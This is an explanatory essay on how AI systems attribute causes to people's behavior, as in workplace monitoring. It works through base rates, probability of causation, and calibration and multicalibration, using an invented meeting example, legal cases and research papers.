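# When AI systems explain why a person behaved as they did: calibration, contestation and disclosure

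## What is an AI system claiming when it explains a person's behavior?

A causal attribution is a claim that a particular state or circumstance made a particular person behave as they did. People constantly make such claims about one another, for example that a colleague snapped because he slept badly, or that a driver drifted over the line because she was reading a message. Psychologists have run experiments on how people do this since the 1940s, and AI systems now make such claims too. Cameras, microphones and keystroke loggers record what identifiable people do, classifiers convert the records into labels such as "distracted" or "engaged", and language models produce plausible explanations for the behavior of anyone a user describes. The subject of an attribution is the person whose behavior it explains, and the recipient is anyone who reads it or acts on it, such as a manager, teacher,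 insurer or chatbot user.

In a hypothetical case, a worker joins a video meeting, slurs some words, and misses two questions from colleagues. Afterwards, an AI assistant with access to the recording writes to the worker's manager that the cause is probably illness, intoxication or disengagement. The manager could read this one-line note as a report of what happened, a finding about the worker's health, a warning about what may happen next month, or an explanation of why the meeting went badly. Each of these readings would need different evidence to support it.

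### Description, detection, prediction and cause

The most modest message the assistant could have sent is a description: the worker's speech was unclear in two stretches, and two questions went unanswered. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, divide data analysis into three kinds of task and define description as a quantitative summary of certain features of the world. Anyone with the recording can check the assistant's description. Word choice still matters, because "slurred" suggests a cause in the worker's mouth or brain, while "unclear" could also mean a problem with the microphone.

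Detection means inferring from the recording a condition the worker was in at the time, such as intoxication. Hernán and his co-authors call this prediction, a word they use for any mapping from some observed features to others, whether or not it concerns the future. One of their examples is Google's algorithm for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, which is based on more than 120,000 images classified by 54 ophthalmologists. A task of this kind needs a large dataset of inputs and outputs, an algorithm that links them, and a measure of performance, often against a gold standard. A machine can then do the rest, and its accuracy in the population studied can be measured by counting how often it is right. The gold standard for intoxication might be a breath test, but it is much less clear what it would be for disengagement.

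A prediction about future conduct, such as that a worker will miss the next deadline or resign by spring, can later be checked against what happens. But a prediction can be highly accurate without explaining why the person behaves that way. Hernán and colleagues point out that a past hospital stay may help predict which heart patients will die, but this does not mean that hospitals should stop admitting them.

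A claim about what caused a person's past conduct is a claim about what would have happened without that cause. If an explanation blames illness for a worker's poor answers in a meeting, it claims that the same worker, with the same questions and the same connection, would have spoken clearly and answered if well. Hernán and his co-authors put causal inference in their third class, counterfactual prediction, and distinguish it sharply from the other classes. It requires knowledge of how the causes are related, which the analyst must usually supply as assumptions that nobody can verify. No score computed from the data can therefore measure the accuracy of the causal answer, even if every measurement is perfect. They give the example of birthweight, which is strongly associated with both smoking in pregnancy and infant death, so an algorithm that uses only associations will tend to adjust for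 it. But smoking itself lowers birthweight, and adjusting for it makes smoking wrongly appear to protect small babies.

The paper deals mostly with average effects in populations. Explaining one worker's behavior on one afternoon requires an even stronger claim, because it depends on the probability of causation, which is the probability that the behavior would not have occurred without the state, given that both occurred. The attribution can be wrong even when the system detects the state correctly. For example, the worker may have had a fever that day but sounded slurred because the laptop was dropping audio.

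In Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett complains that advertised emotion-recognition products routinely confuse measuring something with inferring what it means psychologically, which are "two separate things". Inferring a person's state is also different from identifying its cause. Green (2026), in *Employee listening*, reports that sentiment analysis of workplace messages can detect a falling team mood but not the reason for it, and passes on experts' advice about when to ask people directly.

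### What the "why" is asking

Even a recipient who understands that the claim is causal may not know which question it answers. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 250 publications on explanation, many of them in philosophy and psychology, Miller (2017) argues that people who ask why something happened nearly always mean why it happened rather than something else, which he calls the foil. The foil often stays unspoken, and a good answer for one foil can be useless for another. If the manager wonders why the worker slurred today but spoke clearly yesterday, illness could explain it. If the manager wonders why this worker missed the questions while four colleagues on the same call heard them, a bad line at one end becomes a strong alternative explanation. If the manager wonders why the worker stayed in the meeting instead of logging off sick, illness doesn't answer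 the question. The assistant's note doesn't specify a foil, so the manager will supply one.

The three candidate causes also differ in kind. Miller draws on the psychologist Bertram Malle, who found that people explain unintentional behavior by causes and intentional behavior mainly by reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires someone acted on. Slurring is normally unintentional. Silence after a question may be unintentional, because the worker didn't hear, or intentional, because the worker judged that someone else should answer. Attributing the silence to "disengagement" replaces whatever reason the worker had with an attitude. Miller notes that explanations citing background factors of this sort can make a person look less rational and less in control than explanations that give the person's reasons.

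Illness, intoxication and disengagement are all facts about the worker. Fritz Heider, a founder of research on social attribution, separated internal causes, which belong to the person, from external ones, which belong to the situation. Observers tend to favor internal causes when they explain other people's behavior, which psychologists call correspondence bias. Miller reports the view that this bias arises because observers cannot see the situational factors. He also stresses that research on social attribution concerns how people perceive the causes of behavior, not what the causes are. The same caution applies to emotion-recognition systems, which, according to Scientific American, learn to mimic the judgments that humans make about other humans. A system that reproduced those judgments perfectly would also reproduce the bias.

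### Explaining the output is a different job

Much "explainable AI" research is about why a model produced a particular output. Miller's running example is an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods. If a user asks why it labeled a picture a spider rather than a beetle, the answer is that the animal has eight legs, while a beetle has six. This explains why the program gave that label, but not why the spider behaved as it did.

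The two kinds of explanation are easier to confuse when a person is involved, because both mention the person's behavior. Suppose the manager clicks on the note and reads that "illness" came first because the worker's pauses were long and their pitch was flat. This may describe the assistant's processing exactly, even if the worker was well. Similarly, reason codes, the short statements of the main factors behind a credit score, explain the score but not why the applicant paid late. A manager who sees pauses and pitch listed under a diagnosis will probably take them as further evidence for it, although the assistant already used them to reach it.

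### Where such claims arise

Most of the monitoring equipment is already in ordinary workplaces. Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) describes AI systems that watch delivery drivers, software that tracks keystrokes per minute and the tone and pitch of conversations with customers, and a Burger King headset chatbot that detects when cashiers leave out "please" and "thank you". Cornelius König, a psychologist at Saarland University who reviewed the research on employee monitoring, found little evidence that it improves performance. Monitoring software can also misjudge whether someone is paying attention. The ABA Journal's *'Treated like a robot,' contract lawyers chafe under fickle facial recognition surveillance* describes webcam software that makes lawyers working from home log in again when it registers them as unfocused. The lawyers find it intrusive and error-prone.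 Schools, recruiters and carmakers have tried or adopted related tools to spot bored pupils, rank job candidates and recognize aggressive driving.

A lawsuit in New Jersey illustrates how closely an employer can monitor a remote worker. According to Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026), the plaintiff had worked from home for Sutherland Healthcare Solutions since 2018. She alleges that in August the company announced it would use Sentinel AI, a program that would photograph her through her webcam roughly every three minutes, about 160 times a day. She feared that the pressure would set off her lupus, and her doctor wrote to ask for less frequent monitoring. She says the company offered her a choice between the software, a six-hour round-trip commute each day, and dismissal, and then dismissed her on 8 September. Her lawyers say the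 company denied her a reasonable accommodation under the state's Law Against Discrimination.

These are all allegations, and none of them involves the software explaining her behavior. Sutherland's product page, *Secure Remote Workforces and Protect Data*, advertises webcam analysis that detects "unauthorized objects or faces" and can block access to a system. It describes detecting things in a room rather than states of a person. Still, someone looking through 160 stills of a worker during a lupus flare might see a person who is often away from the desk and could easily attribute that to disengagement, when the doctor's letter would provide the better explanation.

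Absence from the keyboard raises the same problem in a second case from 2026. *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers* (Mion, 2026) reports that twenty-six Meta employees allege the company used AI systems and keystroke monitoring to target people on medical or parental leave for layoffs. Meta replied that its workforce decisions are "made by people" (Tilo, 2026, *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*). Whatever the court decides, a keystroke count is only a description, and it drops to zero both for someone on leave and for someone who has stopped trying.

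In both lawsuits, as reported, managers have to infer for themselves why somebody behaved as they did, because the software doesn't tell them. A language model can make that inference for them. A meeting assistant that already drafts summaries could add a sentence offering a cause, and a user can ask a general chatbot why a colleague went quiet or why a politician stumbled through a speech. The chatbot needs no camera because it relies on the user's description, so it lacks whatever the user leaves out.

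### How probable is each cause?

The assistant's note contains the word "probably", and an example with invented figures shows what would be needed to justify it. The example covers 10,000 worker-meetings, each of them one worker's attendance at one meeting. The worker is ill in 100, intoxicated in 20, disengaged in 1,000, and none of these in the other 8,880, with no worker in two states at once. The base rate of a state is how common it is in the relevant population before anyone looks at the behavior, so the base rate is 1 percent for illness and 0.2 percent for intoxication.

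In this example, "the pattern" means slurred speech together with two missed questions. It appears in 30 percent of the meetings with an ill worker, 50 percent of those with an intoxicated worker, 5 percent of those with a disengaged worker and 0.5 percent of the rest. The 30 percent figure is the pattern's sensitivity as a sign of illness, which is the share of ill workers who show it. Specificity is the share of workers without the illness who do not show it. Of the 9,900 worker-meetings without illness, about 104 contain the pattern, which gives a specificity of 98.9 percent.

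The manager needs the probability that runs the other way, from the pattern to the state. Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(state | pattern) = P(pattern | state) × P(state) ÷ P(pattern)

The last term is how often the pattern appears, whatever the worker's state. Counting meetings gives the same result with less notation. The pattern appears in 30 meetings with ill workers, 10 with intoxicated ones, 50 with disengaged ones and about 44 with the rest, or roughly 134 in total. Each state's probability, given the pattern, is its share of that total.

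| State of the worker | Worker-meetings | Pattern appears in | Meetings with the pattern | Probability given the pattern | Probability if "none of these" is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 100 | 30% | 30 | 22% | 33% |
| Intoxicated | 20 | 50% | 10 | 7% | 11% |
| Disengaged | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 37% | 56% |
| None of these | 8,880 | 0.5% | 44.4 | 33% | – |

Of the four states in the table, intoxication produces the pattern most reliably but is the least probable explanation for it. A manager who took the pattern as evidence of intoxication would accuse a sober worker about 93 times in 100. Disengagement rarely produces the pattern, but it is the most probable explanation because it is so common. The pattern's positive predictive value for illness, meaning the share of flagged cases in which the worker is actually ill, is 22 percent, far below the 98.9 percent in the brochure.

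The three causes the note joined with "or" come to 67 percent together, so its "probably" is defensible. But no single cause reaches 50 percent, and the combined figure doesn't help a manager much, because the manager will have to pick one response. Illness calls for sympathy and perhaps sick leave, intoxication for a disciplinary procedure, and disengagement for an awkward conversation.

The last column shows the probabilities when the list omits "none of these". The 90 meetings with ill, intoxicated or disengaged workers are now the whole total, so each named cause becomes 1.5 times as probable, rising to 33, 11 and 56 percent respectively. Disengagement has gone from a little over a third to more than half without any new evidence about the worker. The order of the three causes and the ratios between them are unchanged, so a reader can't tell from the list that anything is missing.

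Most of what the explanation leaves out is the situation, along with ordinary facts about people, such as a stammer, a numb jaw after the dentist, a question in the worker's third language or a failing connection. Sometimes the missing evidence is in another program. Topedia Blog's *New AI-powered insights for meeting quality in the Teams admin center* (2026) describes a feature Microsoft has added for administrators of its Teams meeting software, which shows where meeting quality is unusual, who is affected and the likely causes. In the running case, an administrator could be reading about a connection fault while the manager reads about intoxication.

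Base rates also change. If a bad flu week raised the number of ill workers from 100 to 500 per 10,000 worker-meetings, with correspondingly fewer in the last row, the same slurring and two missed questions would make illness 59 percent probable. The percentage given for one worker therefore depends partly on other workers, and on someone's choice of which workers to count.

An AI system's stated confidence is credible only if the system is calibrated, so that about 90 in 100 alerts given with 90 percent confidence turn out to be true. Four students are suing over an alert that led police to detain them outside a Maryland high school, after an AI gun detector mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun with 90 percent confidence, according to International Business Times' *AI Flagged Doritos Bag As Gun With 90% Confidence* (2026). An independent investigation found that the alert had been canceled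 before anyone called the police. Identifying an object is easier than finding the cause of someone's conduct. Still, at a school where thousands of snack bags and no guns pass the cameras, every gun alert is false, whatever its stated confidence.

The manager in the running case has to settle three questions before acting on the note. The first is how sure to be, since the most likely named cause has a probability of only 37 percent, and that is the probability that the state was present, which may not have caused the slurring even if it was. The second is how the worker, who might know that the microphone was failing, can answer a claim they may never have seen. The third is whether to tell the worker, the personnel department, or nobody.

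## When can a state be called the cause of what someone did?

In the running case, Bayes' rule gave a 22 percent probability that the worker was ill, given the slurred speech and the two missed questions. The probability that illness made the worker miss the questions can't exceed that figure. It is usually lower, because ill people also miss questions for other reasons, such as a dropped line. How much lower depends on how often the same worker would have shown the same pattern while well.

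### Effects of causes and causes of effects

Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, separate two problems that statisticians often treat with the same tools: finding out what a cause does, such as whether a drug raises the risk of diabetes, and finding out whether the drug gave diabetes to a particular patient who took it. Their main example is a 2014 lawsuit in the United States, in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them type 2 diabetes. In a paper that year, Dawid, David Faigman and Stephen Fienberg had set out what such plaintiffs must show, first that the drug can cause diabetes (general causation) and then that it caused theirs (specific causation). Pfizer won. The court left general causation open only for the 80-milligram dose, and found that neither of two test cases established specific causation.

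Dawid and Musio sort questions about one such plaintiff, Juanita, into four kinds, and the same four apply to the worker.

| Question | Juanita | The worker |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | She has started taking Lipitor. Will she develop diabetes? | The worker is ill. Will they miss questions today? |
| Backcasting | She has diabetes. Did she take Lipitor? | They missed questions. Were they ill? |
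| Decision | Should she take Lipitor, given the risk? | Should an ill worker skip the meeting? |
| Attribution | She took Lipitor and has diabetes. Was it because of the Lipitor? | They were ill and missed questions. Was it because of the illness? |

The 22 percent is the answer to the backcasting question. People have said that such calculations give the "probabilities of causes" ever since Bayes' rule came into use. Dawid and Musio object to the word "causes" because Juanita could have taken the drug and developed diabetes for another reason. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), find the idea of such probabilities in Laplace. They add that statisticians have mostly ignored John Stuart Mill's 1843 warning that the causes of effects are much harder to study than the effects of causes.

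An attribution question is about how known events are connected. Suppose a doctor confirms the worker's fever and the recording confirms the missed questions. The manager still can't tell whether the fever led to the missed questions.

Under the "but for" test that courts often use, Lipitor caused Juanita's diabetes if she would not have developed it without the drug. Nobody can observe what would have happened if she hadn't taken Lipitor as she did, and there is more than one alternative to compare. She might have taken none, taken 40 milligrams instead of 80, or stopped after two years instead of three. For the worker, "but for the illness" could mean the same day without the fever, the same day without the fever or the cold tablets, or the day they would have spent at the office on a better connection. Dawid and Musio write that the choice of what to hold fixed "is a matter of imagination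 rather than science". They cite the lawsuits in which US states claimed health costs from tobacco companies for concealing the dangers of smoking. If the companies had disclosed those dangers, many smokers would have quit and lived longer, perhaps with more years of medical bills. The states' claim seems to require imagining that people lived exactly as long as they did, but in better health. Despite such difficulties, Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, considers some form of counterfactual reasoning unavoidable for questions about what caused a given outcome.

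### The probability of causation

Let X = 1 if the worker was in the state and 0 if not, and let Y = 1 if the pattern appeared. Let Y₀ be what the same worker would have done without the state: 1 if the pattern would have appeared anyway, 0 if not. The probability of causation is then

PC = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

This is the earlier definition in symbols. It gives the chance that the pattern would not have occurred without the state, given that both occurred. Tian and Pearl call this the probability of necessity in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013, dating from 2000). Slurring comes in degrees, and *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the idea to graded outcomes, but the yes-or-no version is easier to follow.

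To estimate it for illness, take 1,000 meetings with an ill worker. The pattern appears in 300 of them. It also appears in 0.5 percent of meetings with a worker in none of the three named states. If the ill workers are otherwise like those workers, 5 of the 1,000 meetings would have shown the pattern even if everyone had been well. If illness never prevents the pattern, those 5 are among the 300. Illness therefore made the difference in the other 295, and 295 ÷ 300 is 98 percent. The same calculation in symbols is

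PC = [P(Y = 1 | X = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0)] ÷ P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

where RR, the risk ratio, is the pattern's rate with the state divided by its rate without it. For illness it is 30 ÷ 0.5, or 60. Each "if" in the derivation is an assumption. The first is that there is no confounding, meaning that nothing else about people in the state makes them more or less likely to show the pattern. The second is that the state never prevents the pattern. Tian and Pearl note that epidemiologists often use this formula as a measure of attribution without stating either assumption.

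| State | Risk ratio | Probability of causation | Meetings with the pattern | Meetings where the state caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 60 | 98% | 30 | 29.5 |
| Intoxicated | 100 | 99% | 10 | 9.9 |
| Disengaged | 10 | 90% | 50 | 45 |
| None of these | – | – | 44.4 | – |

The named states caused the pattern in 84.4 of the 134.4 meetings, or 63 percent, and no named state caused it in the other 37 percent. Disengagement was the most probable state, at 37 percent, ahead of "none of these" at 33 percent. But the probability that disengagement caused the pattern is 33 percent, so the most probable answer to the manager's "why" is that none of the named states did.

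A state can have a high probability of causation without usually having this effect. Tian and Pearl define the probability of sufficiency as the probability that the state would have produced the outcome in someone who had neither the state nor the outcome. For illness, it is about 30 percent in this example, so most healthy workers who got through the meeting would also have got through it if they had been ill.

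### When the assumptions fail

A bad line can garble a worker's speech, cut out questions and, after twenty minutes, make the worker give up on the meeting. The disengagement and the pattern then have a common cause. Suppose that, because of their bad lines, the disengaged workers would have shown the pattern in 4 percent of their meetings even if they had been paying full attention, rather than in 0.5 percent. They show it in 5 percent, so disengagement made the difference in only one in five of the cases where they show the pattern, and its probability of causation falls from 90 to 20 percent. The named states now caused the pattern in 37 percent of cases instead of 63. The probability that the worker was disengaged is unchanged, and a detector checked against each worker's true state would score the same as before.

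The second assumption does less damage when it fails. An ill worker might cancel the dental appointment that would have numbed their jaw, so illness can prevent slurring as well as cause it. The 5 meetings that would have shown the pattern anyway then need not be among the 300, and illness could be responsible for all 300. The formula now gives only a minimum, and Tian and Pearl derive the full range:

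max(0, 1 − 1/RR) ≤ PC ≤ min(1, P(Y = 0 | X = 0) ÷ P(Y = 1 | X = 1))

This gives 98 to 100 percent for illness and 90 to 100 percent for disengagement. The ranges are narrow because the invented risk ratios are large. If a sign appears in 3 percent of people with a state and 2 percent of people without it, the range is 33 to 100 percent. Courts have often treated a risk ratio above 2 as proof that a cause was more probable than not. This is sound if there is no confounding, because the minimum then exceeds 50 percent. Dawid and Musio warn that a ratio below 2 doesn't show that the cause was improbable.

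Where there may be confounding, Tian and Pearl's bounds are

max(0, [P(Y = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1)] ÷ P(X = 1, Y = 1)) ≤ PC ≤ min(1, [P(Y₀ = 0) − P(X = 0, Y = 0)] ÷ P(X = 1, Y = 1))

The new quantity, P(Y₀ = 1), is how often the pattern would appear if nobody were in the state. Recordings of ordinary meetings don't contain it, so it has to come from an experiment or from an observational study that has removed the confounding. Tian and Pearl prove that with ordinary records alone, the probability of causation could be anything from 0 to 1, even if we assume that the state never prevents the pattern. Recording more meetings wouldn't narrow that range. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) similarly gives a lower bound of zero, with observational data alone, for the probability that a cause is both necessary and sufficient for an outcome in a randomly chosen person.

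Combining experimental and observational data can help a great deal. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a Mr. A, who chose to take a drug and died. In an experiment, 16 in 1,000 patients given the drug died, against 14 in 1,000 without it, so the excess-risk formula gives a probability of causation of only 12.5 percent. Outside the experiment, half of patients choose the drug, and 2 in 1,000 of those die, against 28 in 1,000 of those who avoid it. Deaths among those who avoid it therefore make up 14 in 1,000 of all patients. That equals the experiment's death rate without the drug, so if nobody took it, none of the people who chose it would have died. The drug therefore certainly killed Mr. A. Tian and Pearl contrived the numbers, but the example shows how wrong a formula can be when applied to one good experiment. For most attributions at work, even an experiment is unavailable, because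 an employer can't randomly assign staff to have the flu.

### Where the 94 percent for alcohol comes from

The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that alcohol is a causal factor in 94 percent of crashes involving at least one driver at or above the legal limit of 0.08 grams of alcohol per deciliter of blood. The estimate appears in NHTSA's report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026). Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023) calculated it with the excess-risk formula in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*. They put the average crash risk of drivers at or above 0.08 at 17.99 times that of sober drivers, and 16.99 ÷ 17.99 is 94 percent.

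The risk ratios come from Blomberg and colleagues' *Crash Risk of Alcohol Involved Driving* (2005), which sampled almost 15,000 drivers and over 2,800 crashes in one city in California and one in Florida. Blomberg and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, marital status and ethnicity, and for drivers who weren't tested because they refused or fled the scene. These adjustments reduce some confounding, but they can't account for differences that nobody recorded, such as a liking for fast driving even when sober.

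The 94 percent is an average over all drivers above the limit, including very drunk drivers, whose risk is far higher. At exactly 0.08, the risk is 2.69 times a sober driver's, and the same formula gives 63 percent. At 0.10, the risk is 4.79 times a sober driver's, which gives 79 percent. An insurer who quoted 94 percent for a driver who had just reached the limit would be using the average for the whole group instead of the figure for that driver's alcohol level.

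Other facts about the crash can matter more than the alcohol reading. Blincoe and colleagues describe a driver who has been drinking and is waiting at a red light when a driver who is texting hits the car. The police may record the crash as alcohol-involved, though alcohol did not contribute to it. NHTSA cautions in its fact sheet on 2020 road deaths that "alcohol-impaired" means only that an impaired driver was involved. Probabilities drawn from a population apply to a person only if the person resembles that population, a condition Dawid and Musio call exchangeability. The driver at the red light does not meet this condition, because a stationary driver does not resemble the average drunk driver in a crash.

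The estimate also applies only when the alcohol level is known. Blincoe and colleagues find that about 11 percent of people involved in crashes were in crashes where a driver or someone outside the vehicles had an alcohol level of 0.08 or higher. If nothing else is known about a crash, the probability that alcohol at that level was both present and a cause is 11 percent times 94 percent, or about 10 percent. If a camera system infers drunkenness from a swerve, the same calculation applies, with the system's probability that the driver was drunk replacing the 11 percent.

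### Several causes at once

As NHTSA acknowledges in a footnote, the crashes counted in the 94 percent may also have had other causes, such as speeding. Workers can have several states at once too. Leaving aside the background rate, suppose a worker who is both ill and bored shows the pattern in 100 meetings. In 40 of them, illness alone would have been enough but boredom alone would not. In 10 the reverse was true, in 20 either would have been enough, and in 30 it took both. The pattern would have disappeared in 70 meetings without the illness and in 40 without the boredom. The two probabilities of causation add up to 110 percent because the 30 meetings that took both states count toward each. In the 20 meetings where either was enough, neither counts as a cause under the "but for" test, because the other would still have produced the pattern.

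An assistant that divides 100 percent among candidate causes assumes that only one of them can be at work. There is no agreed alternative to this method. Dawid and Musio judge that philosophical accounts of competing causes are still immature, and mention that Joseph Halpern, who tried to define "the actual cause" formally in a 2016 book, admits that he has not fully succeeded.

People often prefer explanations that name a single cause, so a one-word label may persuade them partly because it is one word. Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni, in *A computational framework for understanding the roles of simplicity and rational support*, cite an experiment in which people rated explanations of a patient's symptoms as better and more likely to be true when they named fewer diseases. In their own experiments, people also favored simpler explanations of behavior when these concerned what someone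 liked or disliked, but not when they concerned what someone knew.

Causes can also form a chain. Illness makes a worker tired, and tiredness makes them stop paying attention. The assistant's note listed illness and disengagement as alternatives, but here one led to the other. Suppose the probability of causation is 75 percent for each link, the links are independent, and illness affects attention only through tiredness. If the worker was ill, tired and inattentive, the probability that tiredness caused the inattention is 75 percent, and the probability that illness did is 56 percent, since both links have to hold. Often nobody knows whether the worker was tired. Dawid and Musio report that data from other people on the intermediate stage can then lower the upper bound on the probability that the first cause was responsible, but can't raise the lower bound.

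A bad connection can cause the pattern alone, cause it together with the worker's state, or cause that state. In the running case, 50 of the 134 meetings with the pattern would have shown it regardless of the worker's state, and in about 6 of those the worker was ill, intoxicated or disengaged. A connection log would help to identify them. If the log shows that the audio was dropping, the meeting should be compared with others where the audio was dropping. Suppose the pattern appears in 20 percent of such meetings when the worker is in none of the named states, and in 24 percent when the worker is disengaged. The minimum probability that disengagement was the cause is then 17 percent, down from 90 percent.

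### Do observers favor the person over the situation?

A manager without the log has to guess how much the situation contributed. Gilbert and Malone use a balloon to illustrate how observers do this according to attribution theories. Someone watching it rise allows for the wind and attributes the rest of its movement to the helium. A manager who doesn't know about the bad connection can't allow for it, so attributes the silence entirely to the worker. This is the correspondence bias that Miller's survey described.

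In 1972 the psychologists Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett made the related claim that people explain their own actions by the situation, while observers explain the same actions by lasting traits. Textbooks came to treat this as established. Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007), in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, report that Malle's meta-analysis of 173 studies found almost no such difference. The average effect was between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on the method, and fell to zero after a correction for publication bias. Their own six studies didn't find the classic difference either. They argue that the problem lies in dividing explanations into person and situation. If a woman named Kim didn't vote, "she is lazy" explains this by her character and "her whole family is apolitical" by her surroundings, but neither gives her reason, which might be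 that she trusted none of the candidates. Malle and colleagues did find consistent differences between actors and observers when they distinguished reasons from other explanations.

The meta-analysis is strong evidence against Jones and Nisbett's general claim, but weaker evidence against correspondence bias. It compares actors with observers, and both could overlook the same situational cause, such as a faulty microphone. The average of zero also combines opposite results, since observers favored explanations that cite the person more than actors did for negative events and less than actors did for positive ones. Managers and insurers most want explanations of negative events, such as missed questions and drifting cars.

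## Can a probability about one person be calibrated?

Suppose the assistant's note had given the manager a 20 percent probability that the worker was intoxicated. The worker was either intoxicated or sober, and 20 percent is compatible with both, so nothing the manager learns later about that afternoon can prove the number wrong. The manager can only test the system that produced it, by collecting many cases in which the system gave 20 percent and counting how many of those people were intoxicated. If about one in five were, the system is calibrated at 20 percent.

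### Calibration and its measures

Let p̂ be the probability that a system gives for a state, and let Y be 1 if the person was in that state and 0 if not. The system is perfectly calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p, for every value of p

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applies this condition only to the answer a classifier ranks first. A list of possible causes needs a stronger test that checks each named cause separately. Otherwise, an assistant could pass on its top-ranked causes and still be badly wrong about the 7 percent it gives intoxication further down, which may be the figure the manager reacts to most.

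Few cases share exactly the same p̂, so Guo and colleagues sort them into bins, such as 10 to 20 percent. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between what the system gave and what happened, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |share in the state − average p̂|

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between each probability and the outcome, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports it as an alternative to ECE:

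Brier score = average of (p̂ − Y)²

Lower scores are better on both measures. The table shows both for the 10,000 worker-meetings in the running example, in which 100 workers are ill and 30 of the 134 meetings with the pattern involve an ill worker.

| Probability of illness the system gives | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for everyone | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 1% for everyone (the base rate) | 0 | 0.0099 |
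| 22% after the pattern, 0.7% otherwise | 0 | 0.0093 |
| 100% after the pattern, 0% otherwise | 0.0174 | 0.0174 |

A system that assigns every worker the base rate of illness is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish ill workers from well ones. The system that uses the pattern gets only a slightly better Brier score, because illness is rare and most ill workers don't show the pattern. The detector that is always certain is right in 98 percent of meetings but still scores worse than the base-rate system. Any vendor's figure therefore needs the base-rate system's score beside it for comparison.

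ECE can also be low when a small number of alerts are seriously wrong. If a system gave 60 percent after the pattern instead of 22, and was otherwise accurate, its ECE would be only about half a percentage point, because just 134 of the 10,000 meetings contain the pattern. Yet those 134 are the only meetings a manager would hear about. Guo and colleagues also define maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which would be 38 percentage points here.

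A more accurate model isn't necessarily better calibrated. Guo and colleagues found that an old 5-layer image classifier was well calibrated, while a more accurate 110-layer one was much too confident. They could usually correct the overconfidence with temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a network's confidences using a single number. But they fitted that number to cases with known answers, which an employer doesn't have if it can't find out which workers were ill.

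### Which group does the worker belong to?

The 1 percent base rate for illness describes all workers. Suppose that workers with a child at nursery are ill in 3 percent of their meetings, and that this worker, who has such a child, has been ill in only one of their last 250. With everything else in the example unchanged, a calibrated system could put the probability of illness, given the pattern, at 47 percent if it uses the rate for nursery parents, 22 percent if it uses the rate for all workers, or 10 percent if it uses this worker's own record.

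A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the data don't show which group's rate to use. This is called the reference-class problem. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), Dawid illustrates it with Karl, a student about to sit a statistics exam. Karl's risk of failing could be his failure rate across all his exams, or the failure rate of all students in statistics. Adding details about Karl may not solve the problem, because each one leaves fewer people who match him, until only Karl is left. Dawid sees little evidence that the rate would settle on a stable value before then.

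The actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent. Dawid traces the number to a genetic-testing company's website, which apparently gave risks of "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in either of two genes, so the top of a group's range had become one woman's risk. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, replies that she could call it her own risk, as long as everyone understands that any such number depends on which facts the method uses and how it turns them into a prediction. Höltgen doesn't regard the choice of reference class as a real problem, because people can choose a method that is calibrated on the cases they care about. At work, though, the employer usually makes that choice, and may be content with a system that is right on average across the workforce. The worker cares whether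 it is right for people with the same stammer or the same bad line.

Dawid also works in the opposite direction, starting with a forecast for each individual and testing the forecasts against groups. If it rains every other day and a forecaster always announces 50 percent, the forecasts are calibrated over all days but fail on the odd-numbered days, when it either always or never rains. Dawid's strictest test allows any subset of days that a checker could pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays after two wet days. In 1982 he proved that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass every such test, their forecasts become almost identical in the long run.

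That result comes close to giving each person a correct probability, but it holds only in the limit. Anyone could change the forecasts for a finite number of people and still pass the test, so the test doesn't determine any particular worker's probability. No general method is sure to produce forecasts that pass, either. The probabilities also depend on the information used, so a system with access to the connection log and one without it could both pass while giving the same worker different probabilities. Dawid would advise using the log where it is available, since the less informed probability is just an average of the better ones.

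### What multicalibration guarantees

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, give a computer a way to check many subsets with limited data. Their first example is a lender who gives everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying. These predictions are calibrated for the community, but they hurt the members who would have repaid. A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated, to within a chosen margin, inside every group in a specified collection. The groups can overlap and combine several facts, such as night-shift workers over 50 who join by phone.

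The algorithm looks for a group and a probability level at which the predictions are off by more than the margin, moves those predictions toward the observed rate, and repeats until it finds no more. The final predictor is at least as accurate, in squared error, as the original. The algorithm would change the predictions of a system that gives everyone the base rate. *ProbabilityBench* (2026), which tests models on simulated cases with known probabilities, found that such a system did substantially worse on multicalibration than a simple statistical model.

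The guarantee covers only groups that are large enough and that a rule can identify from the recorded data. If nobody recorded which workers stammer, a multicalibrated system could give all of them too high a probability of intoxication. Somebody has to specify the collection of groups, and *Clustered Calibration* (2025) warns that the method may overlook groups left out of it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also assume that the outcomes in the data are correct.

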